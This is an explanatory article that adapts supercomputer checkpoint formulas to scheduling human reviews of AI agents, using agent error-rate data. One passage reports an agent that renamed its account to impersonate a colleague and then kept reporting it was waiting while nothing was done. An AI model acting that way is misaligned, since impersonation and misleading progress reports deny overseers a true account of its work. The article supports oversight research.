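# How often to review an AI agent's work: checkpoint formulas from computing applied to human review

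## Checkpoint-restart computing and the formulas of Young and Daly

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person directing each step. Its work can run for hours. A person can interrupt it at intervals for a review, a pause in which they judge the work so far and either accept it or send it back. Reviews every few minutes use up the time the agent was supposed to save, but an agent that works unchecked until evening may have spent most of the day building on a mistake from the morning. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *When Should Users Check?*, noting that confirming every step is tedious and that confirming only at the end means one early error can force a complete restart.

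People who run large computers faced this trade-off decades earlier. A long calculation can crash, so the program periodically saves a copy of its state, and the calculation pauses during each save. After a crash, the operators return to the last saved state and redo the work from there, which is called a rollback. Overhead is the time spent on saves and redone work (or, for an agent, on reviews and redone work) as a share of the useful work. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) gave a one-line formula for the interval between saves that keeps overhead lowest. Daly's *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006) worked out how the best interval changes when crashes are so frequent that Young's approximations no longer hold.

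### Saved states and lost work

A large simulation may need three weeks on several thousand processors. Its results so far are held in the processors' working memory, and when a processor crashes, the contents of its memory are lost. The processors constantly exchange intermediate results, so the others can't continue without it. If nothing has been saved to disk, the operators have to restart the simulation from the beginning.

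The remedy is checkpoint-restart. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues describe the usual routine in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*. At set intervals, all the processors pause together and each writes its share of the program's state to storage that survives a crash. When a processor fails, a spare takes its place, every processor reads back the last complete copy, and the calculation resumes from that point. The crash loses the work done since that copy, plus the time spent waiting for the spare and reading the copy back.

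Big machines crash often because they have so many parts. A job on p processors fails p times as often as a job on one. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that one H100, a chip widely used for training AI models, fails about once every 50,000 hours, or roughly six years. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would have a failure every 30 minutes. Data Center Dynamics' *Frontier supercomputer suffering daily hardware failures during testing* reported that the programme director of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said the mean time between failures on a system of that size was hours, not days.

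When Young wrote, checkpointing was already standard practice, and operators chose how often to save by rules of thumb that he thought had little basis. Much later, large computing centres told El-Sayed and Schroeder (*Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*) that they still used rules like "checkpoint once every hour".

### Young's formula

W is the amount of work between two saves, C is the time one save takes, and μ is the mean time between failures. For an agent, μ is the average amount of work done before an error that spoils what follows. The survey by Bautista-Gomez and colleagues uses the simplest derivation, which analysts at Epoch AI also found on their own before noticing that Young had done so in 1974. It adds up two kinds of lost time.

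The first is the time spent saving. The program saves once every W hours of work, and each save takes C hours, so saving adds C/W hours per hour of work.

The second is the cost of redoing work. A crash comes once every μ hours on average and destroys whatever the program has done since the last save. It is as likely to strike early in an interval as late, so on average it strikes halfway through and destroys W/2 hours of work. Spread over the μ hours between crashes, that is W/(2μ) per hour of work. Together:

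overhead = C/W + W/(2μ)

Longer intervals shrink the first term and swell the second. To find the lowest point, set the derivative with respect to W to zero:

−C/W² + 1/(2μ) = 0, which gives W = √(2μC)

Substituting this W into the two terms gives √(C/(2μ)) for each, so the total is √(2C/μ). The terms must be equal at the best interval because their product is C/(2μ) whatever W is, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal. Operators can therefore check the interval without estimating μ. A machine that spends much more time saving than redoing lost work is saving too often, and one that spends much less is saving too seldom.

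Because of the square root, a machine that fails a quarter as often should save half as often, and its overhead falls by half. If each save instead takes a quarter of the time, the overhead also falls by half, but the program should save twice as often.

Young's worked example is an IBM 360/50 that ran 144 hours a week, handled two jobs at once and had 19.5 errors a week. He put the mean time between failures at 14.72 hours (883 minutes) of job time, and a save took 15 seconds. The formula gives √(2 × 0.25 × 883) minutes, or about 21 minutes between saves. The overhead at that interval is 2.4%, half from saving and half from redoing lost work. Under the hourly rule of thumb, it would have been about 3.8%.

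His own derivation of the formula was longer. He assumed that failures arrive at random with a constant hazard rate (the chance of a failure per unit of work, given that none has happened yet) of 1/μ. He worked out the average time lost per failure exactly, found the condition for its minimum, and only then approximated by assuming that C is small compared with μ. He knew that the constant rate was a simplification, and wrote that in practice failures tend to cluster because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. He counted operator errors, programming errors and bad data as failures, as well as broken hardware.

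Young also assumed that someone or something notices a failure almost as soon as it happens. Computer scientists call such a failure a fail-stop error. His paper gives this assumption only half a sentence, but it matters more for agents than all the others. Errors that stay hidden until somebody looks, known as silent errors, change the calculation. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a related square-root law for AI agents whose errors surface only at an automatic check.

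If the calculation continues during a save at a fraction α of its normal speed, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give the best interval as √(2μ(1 − α)C). The formula counts only the working time lost to the save, which is (1 − α)C. At α = 1, saving doesn't slow the work, so the program should save continuously.

### How little a wrong interval costs

Suppose an operator uses an interval k times the best one. The saving cost is then 1/k of what it was and the cost of redone work is k times what it was. Since each made up half of the total, the overhead grows by a factor of

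(k + 1/k)/2

Doubling or halving the optimal interval raises the overhead by 25%. An interval 40% too long raises it by about 6%, and one three times the optimum raises it by 67%. These are percentages of the overhead, so on a machine that loses 4% of its time at best, doubling the interval raises the loss to 5%. On a machine that already loses half its time, the same mistake wastes much more time.

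An error in estimating μ does even less harm, because μ enters the formula under a square root. Overestimating μ by a factor of two makes the interval 1.41 times the optimal length and raises the overhead by 6%. El-Sayed and Schroeder tested this using the failure logs of 20 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover nearly a decade and 23,600 failures. For each system, they simulated a job that used the whole machine, with save times from 20 seconds to an hour. Misjudging the mean time to failure by a factor of two in either direction raised the wasted time by 5–10%, close to what the formula predicts.

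The same simulations are the best evidence that assuming a constant hazard rate does little harm. The failure rates at Los Alamos varied over time. Some machines failed much more in their first months, and others failed more for a while after new software was installed. For each log, El-Sayed and Schroeder found the best fixed interval in hindsight and compared it with the interval from Young's formula. In most cases, the time wasted under the formula was within 2% of the best. The formula did no worse on the machines whose failure rates were furthest from constant. Operators also didn't need to know μ beforehand. Estimating it with a simple average over the last month or so of failures gave nearly the same result, and did slightly better on two machines with very changeable failure rates because the interval could follow the changes.

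(The comparison is with the best *fixed* interval. If the hazard rate falls as a job goes on, the gaps between saves should lengthen, and a schedule with unequal gaps could in principle beat any fixed one.)

Jones, Daly and DeBardeleben (2012), in *Application monitoring and checkpointing in HPC*, ran simulations with real workload data, found the same insensitivity, and concluded that it may be better to overestimate μ than to underestimate it. One reason is that, under the formula for k, doubling μ adds as much overhead as halving it, but people tend to think of errors in hours rather than ratios. If the true μ is 10 hours, a guess of 15 raises the overhead by 2% and a guess of 5 raises it by 6%.

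A recent training run shows the flat bottom of the curve on a working machine. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on a 60-server cluster training a language model, with an average of 56.2 hours between failures. In the first and longest phase, a save took about 18 seconds. The formula gives a best interval of 45 minutes, but the team saved every 133.5 minutes, about three times as long. With those inputs, the overhead comes to 2.20%, against a minimum of about 1.33%. In the last phase, saves took 30 seconds and the team saved every 81.5 minutes, 1.4 times the best interval, for an overhead of 1.82% against a minimum of 1.72%. Saving too seldom therefore added less than one percentage point of the machine's time in the first phase and about a tenth of a point in the last.

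Those overheads were calculated from the formula using measured save times and failure rates, so they don't test it. But *From Detection to Recovery* also reports a direct measurement of lost work, which does bear on the derivation. Across 23 runs that ended abnormally, the average loss was 0.98 hours of training. Most saves in the period were about 2.2 hours apart, so the halfway assumption predicts a loss of about 1.1 hours. The assumption held up reasonably well on average, even though the individual losses were very uneven. Some runs ended minutes after a save because an operator stopped them, and others crashed two or three hours after one.

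### Daly's refinement

The simple derivation assumes that each interval has at most one crash, which falls exactly in the middle, and it ignores the time that a restart takes. These simplifications don't matter while crashes are rare, but they matter a lot when μ is only a few times longer than a save. Daly looked for a formula that would hold in that case too.

His result has a shorter derivation than the one he published. Consider one stretch of work plus the save that secures it, W + C hours in all. With a constant hazard rate the chance of getting through the stretch without a crash is e^(−(W+C)/μ). So the machine needs e^((W+C)/μ) attempts on average, and all but one of them end in a crash. Crashes come once per μ hours of running, so this many crashes take up μ(e^((W+C)/μ) − 1) hours, and that is the average time to finish the stretch. A restart takes R hours and can itself crash, which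 multiplies the whole by e^(R/μ). A job with T hours of useful work contains T/W stretches, so:

total time = (T/W) · μ · e^(R/μ) · (e^((W+C)/μ) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero leaves the exact condition for the best interval:

(1 − W/μ) · e^((W+C)/μ) = 1

This matches, term for term, the equation Young reached in 1974 just before he started to simplify. Daly added a much more accurate solution and a model of running time that allows for repeated crashes and for crashes during restarts.

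R drops out of the condition because it appears in a factor that increases the total time by the same proportion for every interval, so it doesn't affect which interval is best. Rougher models wrongly make the best interval depend on R, as a by-product of their approximations, and they disagree on the direction. Daly's own first-order version gives √(2C(μ + R)), so slower restarts call for longer intervals. Benoit's 2016–17 lecture course, *Fault tolerance techniques for high-performance computing*, accounts for time slightly differently and gets μ − R under the root, where R includes the wait for a spare processor.

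The exact condition has a solution in terms of the Lambert function, which is the function L that satisfies L(z)·e^(L(z)) = z. In those terms W = μ(1 + L(−e^(−C/μ − 1))). Nobody wants to work that out on the back of an envelope, so Daly expanded it in a series and kept three terms:

W ≈ √(2μC) · [1 + (1/3)·√(C/(2μ)) + (1/9)·(C/(2μ))] − C, for C below 2μ

W ≈ μ, for C of 2μ or more

A job that uses this interval takes at most 0.2% longer than one that uses the exact optimum. Expanding the bracket gives a second term of C/3 and a third that is tiny in ordinary cases, so the best interval is roughly Young's interval minus two-thirds of the time a save takes. Even the crudest version, √(2μC) − C, makes the job at most 5% longer than the optimum, provided that W is set to μ once C exceeds half of μ.

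The limit W = μ follows from the exact condition, written as 1 − W/μ = e^(−(W+C)/μ). The right-hand side is always above zero, so W is always below μ. As saves get slower, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and W approaches μ. When a save takes twice as long as the machine stays up on average, most attempts to finish one fail, and a job takes about 19 times as long as its useful work even if restarts are instant.

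Daly checked his formula against simulated runs of a 500-hour job, with 5-minute saves, 10-minute restarts and up to 10,000 runs per case. Only the mean time between interrupts changed from case to case. The last column of the table follows from his formula for total time.

| Mean time between interrupts | Best interval, Young | Best interval, Daly | Run time per hour of useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
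| 24 hours | 120 min | 117 min | 1.10 hours |
| 6 hours | 60 min | 57 min | 1.22 hours |
| 15 minutes | 12.2 min | 9.1 min | 5.0 hours |

At 24 hours the first-order model predicted both the best interval and the total run time well. At 6 hours its run-time estimate was becoming less accurate, though its interval was still reasonable. At 15 minutes it failed entirely, in Daly's judgement, while the full model still matched the simulated medians almost exactly.

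In the last case, the first-order model's error in the interval matters much less than its error in the predicted running time. Young's interval of 12.2 minutes is a third longer than Daly's 9.1, but by Daly's formula it makes the whole job only about 3% longer. The first-order version with the restart term recommends 15.8 minutes, which makes the job about 11% longer. At that interval, it predicts about 3.1 hours of running time per hour of useful work, while Daly's full formula gives 5.6 hours. Someone who used the first-order model to decide whether the job was worth running at all would be badly misled.

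Benoit suggests keeping the interval below about 0.27μ, since at that length only 3% of intervals contain more than one crash. At Young's optimum, the ratio W/μ equals √(2C/μ), which is also the overhead, so the simple formula can be trusted as long as the overhead it predicts is below roughly a quarter. Daly's condition gives an exact version of this equality. If restarts are ignored, the share of total run time lost at the best interval is W/μ, so a machine whose best interval is a tenth of its mean time between failures loses a tenth of its time, regardless of the hardware's speed.

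### Figures from working machines

Benoit's lectures give an example of a machine that grows while the time to save its state stays at 20 minutes. With one failure a day, the best interval between saves is about four hours, and the machine wastes 17% of its time. A machine ten times larger fails ten times a day and wastes 53%. At a hundred failures a day the waste reaches 100%, so the machine completes no work.

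"Waste" in these figures is a share of the total run time, whereas overhead is a share of the useful work. The two are close when small but far apart when large. For example, a machine that wastes half its time has an overhead of 100%. Benoit computes the waste as √(2C/μ), well outside the range where that approximation is good. Daly's exact condition, again with instant restarts, gives 16%, 44% and 90% for the three cases. The largest machine would still make progress, but only at a tenth of its speed, so Benoit's conclusion that bigger machines need more reliable parts and faster saves still stands.

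Builders of AI training clusters chose to make saves faster. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips over 54 days and had 419 failures, about one every three hours. Epoch AI estimated from the size of the model's state and the speed of Meta's storage that a save takes about 2.5 seconds. The best interval between saves is then about 4 minutes, and the training run loses 2.1% of its time. If each save took 20 minutes at the same failure rate, the simple formula would give a loss of nearly half.

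The 2.1% excludes restarts. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reading the saved state back onto all the chips takes 5 minutes, which would add nearly another 3% at one failure every three hours. So the formula may minimise only the smaller part of the lost time. On the 60-server cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, each crash destroyed about an hour of training, but getting the job running again by hand took a median of 3.3 hours, partly because some failures came at night or at weekends. In the four cases where automatic retries worked, the median was 1.9 hours.

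On very large clusters, restarting after failures can take more time than the work itself. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that jobs at Meta on about 32,000 chips lose 3–5% of their time to checkpoint-based recovery. At 100,000 chips, a failure comes every 18 minutes, and the whole system then needs 10 minutes to find a replacement, reconnect the chips and load the last save. That leaves 8 minutes of work in every 18, or 44%. Changing the checkpoint interval can't reduce the restart time, R, which doesn't appear in the condition for the best interval. Meta's engineers instead split the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that when one group fails the others keep training. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of effective time to 80%.

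Most failures in Meta's 32,000-chip job stopped the machine at once, as Young assumed, and automatic systems often handled them well. The exceptions were numerical faults and silent data corruption, which caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days.

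## The formula for errors that stay hidden until a review

Silent errors were the exception in Meta's 32,000-chip job. Among AI agents they are the usual kind of error, and they change the formula. Most of the checkpoint model still carries over, with its parts matched like this:

| Supercomputer | AI agent | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Error that spoils the work after it | one per μ hours of work |
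| Saving the program's state | Saving the agent's files, plus a review that judges them | C for the save, V for the review |
| Work between two saves | Work between two reviews | W |
| Reading back the last save and restarting | Returning to the last accepted state and re-briefing the agent | R |

Checkpointing against crashes is a poor match for reviewing an agent's work in two ways. Operators learn of a crash at once, but an agent usually keeps working after it makes a mistake. Saving a supercomputer's state also takes a long time, whereas saving an agent's files takes almost no time and the slow step is a person judging them.

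### Errors that nobody notices

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, and the run ended with nothing copied. Nothing crashed, and only someone who read the log would have known that the run had failed in its first few minutes.

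They then looked for the same pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Claude, Anthropic's model, read each run in full and recorded where the fault that caused the failure entered. In the 88 runs that came from question-answering tasks, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between fault and visible failure was 67% of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of them. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the agents' responses fully removed the error.

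The 67% gap is partly a matter of definition, because Wang and colleagues date the visible failure to when the agents give their final answer or the run ends. The detection figures are better evidence. They come only from failed runs, so they can't show what share of all agent errors go unnoticed, but μ excludes errors that an agent notices and repairs. There was no second set of human annotations to compare with Claude's, but in 59% of the 88 runs, Claude's answer fell within one step of the mistake that earlier human labellers had called decisive.

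Agents also crash, and sometimes even a crash goes unnoticed. In one set of 58 runs, the model provider's content filter cut off the lead agent 26 times. In 25 of those cases, the software running the agents printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### Cheap saves and expensive reviews

Tools for saving an agent's state already exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Checkpointing* describes the one in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. By default, Inspect saves the agent's messages, files and event history every 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and rejects any save that would move more than 4 gigabytes. A supercomputer's save, by comparison, can run to several terabytes. After the first save, Inspect copies only the files that have changed. If a save fails, it logs a warning and the agent carries on.

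These saves protect against crashes but not against silent errors, because a save made after an error contains the error. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, considered whether a supercomputer could keep many old saves and go back to the last good one. They saw three problems: the saves take up a lot of storage, all the saves still in storage may be corrupt, and nobody knows which save is the last good one. The first two matter less for an agent, whose saves are small enough to keep them all. The third still applies, so somebody has to check the agent's work. Benoit and colleagues considered this problem the most serious, because unlimited storage wouldn't solve it.

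### The best interval under full redo

Bautista-Gomez and colleagues analyse the simplest remedy, which is to check the work just before every save. If it passes, the operators know the new save is good. If it fails, they know the error struck after the last save, and they go back to that one. For an agent, this means a person reviews each stretch of work and either accepts it or has the agent redo all of it.

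As in Young's derivation, two kinds of cost add up. Each W hours of work carries one review and one save, which adds (V + C)/W per hour of work. An error strikes once every μ hours on average, and the reviewer finds it only at the end of the interval. It makes no difference whether it struck early or late, because the agent has to redo all W hours either way. That adds W/μ per hour of work, where Young had W/(2μ). Together:

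overhead = (V + C)/W + W/μ

Setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives the best interval:

W = √(μ(V + C))

At that interval each term equals √((V + C)/μ), so the overhead is 2√((V + C)/μ). Saving an agent's files takes so little time that you can usually drop C, which leaves W = √(μV) and an overhead of 2√(V/μ).

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and the agent makes one serious error every 16 hours of work. The best interval is √(16 × 0.25) = 2 hours, and the overhead is 25%, half for reviews and half for redone work.

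This leaves out two small delays after each error. Someone has to brief the agent again, which takes R hours, and then review the new attempt, which takes V hours. Together they add (R + V)/μ to the overhead. Like a slow restart on a supercomputer, a slow re-briefing increases the time lost to each error but hardly changes the best interval.

V and W need the same unit so that the two terms can be added. If the goal is to finish the task sooner, V is the time the agent is idle during a review, and W and μ have to be in hours of the agent's running time. If the goal is to save money, V is the price of a review divided by the price of one hour's worth of agent work. A $20 review of an agent that does an hour of skilled work for $5 has a V of 4 hours, even if the reviewer needed only 15 minutes. So V can be large compared with μ even when reviews are quick.

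Benoit and colleagues also give the best interval for a machine that has both crashes and silent errors, at rates of λ_F and λ_S per hour:

W = √(2(V + C)/(λ_F + 2λ_S))

This formula counts a silent error twice as much as a crash, because a silent error loses a whole interval of work and a crash loses half of one on average. The formula assumes the machine saves only after a check. An agent can save its work much more often than anyone reviews it, and a crash then loses only the few minutes of work since the last automatic save. The review interval therefore doesn't need to account for crashes.

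### Why Young's formula gives the wrong interval

When errors stay hidden until a review, the best interval between reviews is √(μV), where V is the time a review takes. Young's formula for crashes, √(2μC), where C is the time a save takes, includes the 2 because it assumes that a crash destroys half an interval of work on average. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues warn against simply replacing C with V, because a silent error destroys the whole interval. The resulting formula, √(2μV), makes the interval 41% too long.

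The longer interval raises the overhead by only 6%, according to the rule for wrong intervals, (k + 1/k)/2 with k = √2. The error in the predicted overhead is much larger. In the example above, Young's formula gives an interval of 2.8 hours and predicts an overhead of 17.7%, but the real overhead at that interval is 26.5%. The real overhead is exactly 1.5 times the prediction for any V and μ, so a manager who uses Young's formula to budget for reviews and redone work will always set aside a third too little.

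### When the reviewer can keep the work before the error

Redoing the whole interval is wasteful if the reviewer can tell where the work went wrong. Suppose the reviewer finds the first error in the interval and returns the agent to a save from just before it. If errors occur halfway through the interval on average, as Young's formula assumes for crashes, the agent redoes W/2 hours of work. The overhead is V/W + W/(2μ), which is Young's expression with V in place of C. The best interval is again √(2μV), and the overhead is again √(2V/μ).

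So Young's formula is still right in this case, though for a different reason. A silent error spoils the work done between the error and the next review, which is half an interval on average. A crash loses the same amount on average, but from the work done since the last save.

But finding the error takes time. If diagnosis takes d hours per error, it adds d/μ to the overhead. This doesn't depend on W, so the best interval stays the same. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for computers whose errors come to light after a random delay. The best interval between saves is still about √(2μC), however long the delay, because the delay acts like extra downtime after each error. This corrects an earlier paper, which had added the average delay to μ under the root. The proof assumes that someone can tell when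 the error happened.

Keeping the good work saves time as long as √(2V/μ) + d/μ is less than 2√(V/μ), or when d is below 0.59 × √(μV). With 15-minute reviews and 16 hours between errors, the reviewer can spend up to about 70 minutes finding each error before redoing the whole two hours would take less time overall.

Diagnosis may also take longer when there is more work to search. If diagnosis takes a fraction δ of the interval, the best interval is √(μV/(½ + δ)), and at δ = ½ diagnosis no longer has an advantage over a full redo. Aupy and colleagues point out that a binary search keeps diagnosis short. It checks the save in the middle of the interval, then the one in the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on, so sixteen saves need only four checks. This works only if an error, once made, is visible in every later save.

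They also calculated how much a supercomputer gains by saving several times per check and, after an error, checking the saves one by one, starting with the latest. Even when a save took 6 seconds and a check took 100, the best pattern had only three saves per check. The gain over one save per check was small because the extra checks after each error offset most of it. A reviewer who has to reread the work at each earlier save would lose time in the same way.

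The halfway assumption also may not hold. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, half of the faults entered in the first 18% of the run. If someone reviews such a run only at its end, keeping the work before the first error typically saves less than a fifth of the run. If the agent has to redo a share f of the interval after each error, the best interval is √(μV/f) and the overhead is 2√(fV/μ), not counting diagnosis. Full redo corresponds to f = 1 and the halfway assumption to f = ½. At f = 0.82, keeping the good work lowers the overhead by only 9% compared with full redo, and diagnosis could easily cancel that saving.

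### The exact form

The square-root formula assumes that errors are rare compared with reviews. An exact version is easy to derive if errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, saving and re-briefing take no time, and the agent redoes the whole interval after a failed review.

As in the derivation of Daly's formula, the agent needs e^(W/μ) attempts on average to get through W hours without an error. Every attempt, good or bad, takes the full W hours plus a review of V. The time per hour of useful work is therefore

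e^(W/μ) · (W + V)/W

The logarithm of this has the same minimum and is easier to differentiate. Setting its derivative to zero gives

1/μ + 1/(W + V) − 1/W = 0

which rearranges to W² + VW = μV. The positive solution is

W = (√(V² + 4μV) − V)/2

Daly's problem requires the Lambert function because a crash cuts an attempt short at a random moment. Here every failed attempt takes equally long, so a quadratic equation is enough. The general formula of Benoit and colleagues gives the same expected time when the crash rate, save time and recovery time are all zero.

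When V is small, the best interval is close to √(μV) − V/2, which is the simple answer minus half a review. When V is very large, W approaches μ but never reaches it, as in Daly's model. The table compares the two formulas for an agent that makes one error every 16 hours.

| Review cost V | Best interval, simple | Best interval, exact | Overhead, simple | Overhead, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 hours | 1.9 hours | 25% | 27% |
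| 1 hour | 4 hours | 3.5 hours | 50% | 60% |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 6.2 hours | 100% | 142% |
| 16 hours | 16 hours | 9.9 hours | 200% | 386% |

Again, the simple formula is much better for choosing the interval than for predicting the overhead. When a review takes 4 hours, the simple formula gives an interval of 8 hours and predicts an overhead of 100%. The actual overhead at that interval is 147%, only slightly above the minimum of 142%. So the exact formula is worth using mainly to decide whether to use the agent at all, and only when the simple formula predicts an overhead above about a third.

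A real task also has a fixed length, so it has to be divided into a whole number of stretches, each ending in a review. The stretches should be equal, because the expected time for a stretch rises more and more steeply with its length. For a 10-hour task with 1-hour reviews and an error every 16 hours, the exact interval of 3.5 hours would give 2.8 stretches, so the choice is between two and three. With three stretches, the task takes 16.0 hours on average, including reviews and redone work. With two it takes 16.4 hours, and with a single review at the end it takes 20.6.

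### Published versions of the formula

Zhao and colleagues derived the same closed form for an AI model that works through a chain of steps, with the cost of a check expressed in model calls. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had to carry out 16 steps of arithmetic on 16-digit numbers, each step using the result of the one before. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, or about one in 20. A program checked the results without error, and the experimenters set the price of a check at 1, 4 or 16 model calls. For those prices the formula gives intervals of 4.0, 7.1 and 11.6 steps. The cheapest of the intervals they tried were 4, 8 and 16 steps, as they had forecast. (At the highest price, the predicted costs of 8 and 16 steps differ by less than 1%, so little depends on the choice.)

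In a further test, they fixed their rule for choosing an interval before applying it to 100 new chains, counting each check as 0.874 of a model call. The rule gave an interval of four steps. Of the policies that met their reliability target, this one used the fewest calls, 25.2 per chain, exactly as forecast.

That is good evidence for the mathematics when a program does the checking and the steps are short and alike. It is little evidence about human reviewers, who are slower and make mistakes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the silent-error formula with a human reviewer in place of the automatic check. The closest models are those of Zhou and colleagues, who choose confirmation points in a task made of separate steps, and Luo and Ding's *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026), which spreads a limited number of human reviews over the stages of a task.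 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also weighs review cost against errors that spread, but its model sets the share of actions a person reviews, not the spacing between reviews.

### Assumptions

The formulas for full redo depend on the following assumptions.

- Errors strike at random and at a constant rate, and one error doesn't make another more likely. This isn't quite true even of computers, where Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that one failure often sets off others. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another, yet the cost forecasts held. They also proved that if the error rate always stays between two limits, the expected cost of any interval stays between the costs at those limits.
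- An error spoils all the work after it in the interval. If the damage is confined to one paragraph or one file, the agent can repair that part and the formula overstates the loss.
- The reviewer catches every error and never rejects good work. The automatic checks on supercomputers fall short of this, and so do people.
- A review costs the same however much work it covers. If part of the cost grows in proportion to the work, roughly speaking only the fixed part belongs in the formula as V. If all of it grows in proportion, longer intervals save nothing on reviews, and Zhao and colleagues show that the best policy is to check after every step.
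- The agent can return fully to the last accepted state. Inspect's saves, for example, don't cover effects on outside systems, such as an email that the agent has already sent.
- A new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first one was. This fails when the cause of the error is in the plan or the instructions, because the agent then starts again with the same fault.

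## How often AI agents make errors

The review formulas depend on μ, an agent's mean work between harmful errors. A computing centre can calculate its own μ from a failure log, but silent errors don't appear in logs. Most evidence about agents is therefore indirect and comes from how their success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. An agent then attempts the tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to its success rate:

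success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Horizons are measured in human time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean doubling every 4.2 months on average, but the two figures come from different sets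 of tasks. If μ grows in step with the horizon, the best review interval grows with its square root and, at the reported rate, doubles about every seven months.

### The half-life model

A horizon gives the success rate at only one task length, so calculating μ from it requires an assumption about other lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one, a constant hazard rate per minute of human time. An agent is then as likely to fail in the last minute of a long task, if it gets that far, as in the first, and its success rate on a task of t hours is e^(−t/μ). Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

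Under this assumption, the horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom:

e^(−h/μ) = ½, which gives μ = h/ln 2 ≈ 1.44h

A horizon of 27 hours gives a μ of about 39 hours. The average is longer than the half-life because a few runs would go on for a very long time without an error. Using the horizon itself as μ would make the review interval 17% too short, which hardly matters.

The longest task that an agent completes with probability p is μ · ln(1/p). For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, this length is 8.7 hours at 80% success, 4.1 hours at 90% and 23 minutes at 99%.

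Ord fitted this curve to METR's 2025 data by eye and found that it did about as well overall as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. The constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with the actual 15. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The checkpoint formulas make much the same assumptions. But Ord only claimed that the rate was roughly constant, and didn't know whether the pattern would hold outside METR's tasks, which all had automatic scoring, generous resource limits and no other agents.

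### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time:

success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how long the agent typically lasts, and the shape κ sets how the hazard rate changes during the task. The rate is constant when κ = 1, which gives the same curve as Ord's. It falls when κ is below 1 and rises when κ is above 1.

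Hamilton found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent keeps a higher risk of random failure throughout. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, because every model's shape parameter came out below 1. A better fit alone would not have settled the question, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better.

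The shape makes a large difference for short tasks. The table gives the longest task an agent can complete at each success rate if its 50% horizon is 27 hours.

| Success rate | Constant rate (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Reviews divide a long task into short stretches, so the agent's failure rate on short tasks matters more to a reviewer than the 50% point. At κ = 0.6, about 13.5% of two-hour tasks fail. A constant rate of one error every 14 hours would give the same failure rate, so the agent's effective μ for two-hour stretches is 14 hours rather than 39.

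However, the data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull with METR's curve on 14 language models, and each fitted better on seven. The curves are nearly the same between 20% and 80% success but differ outside that range. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Why a mixture of tasks looks like falling risk

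Ord and Hamilton both interpret a curve that compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved that such a curve can't show how risk changes within a task.

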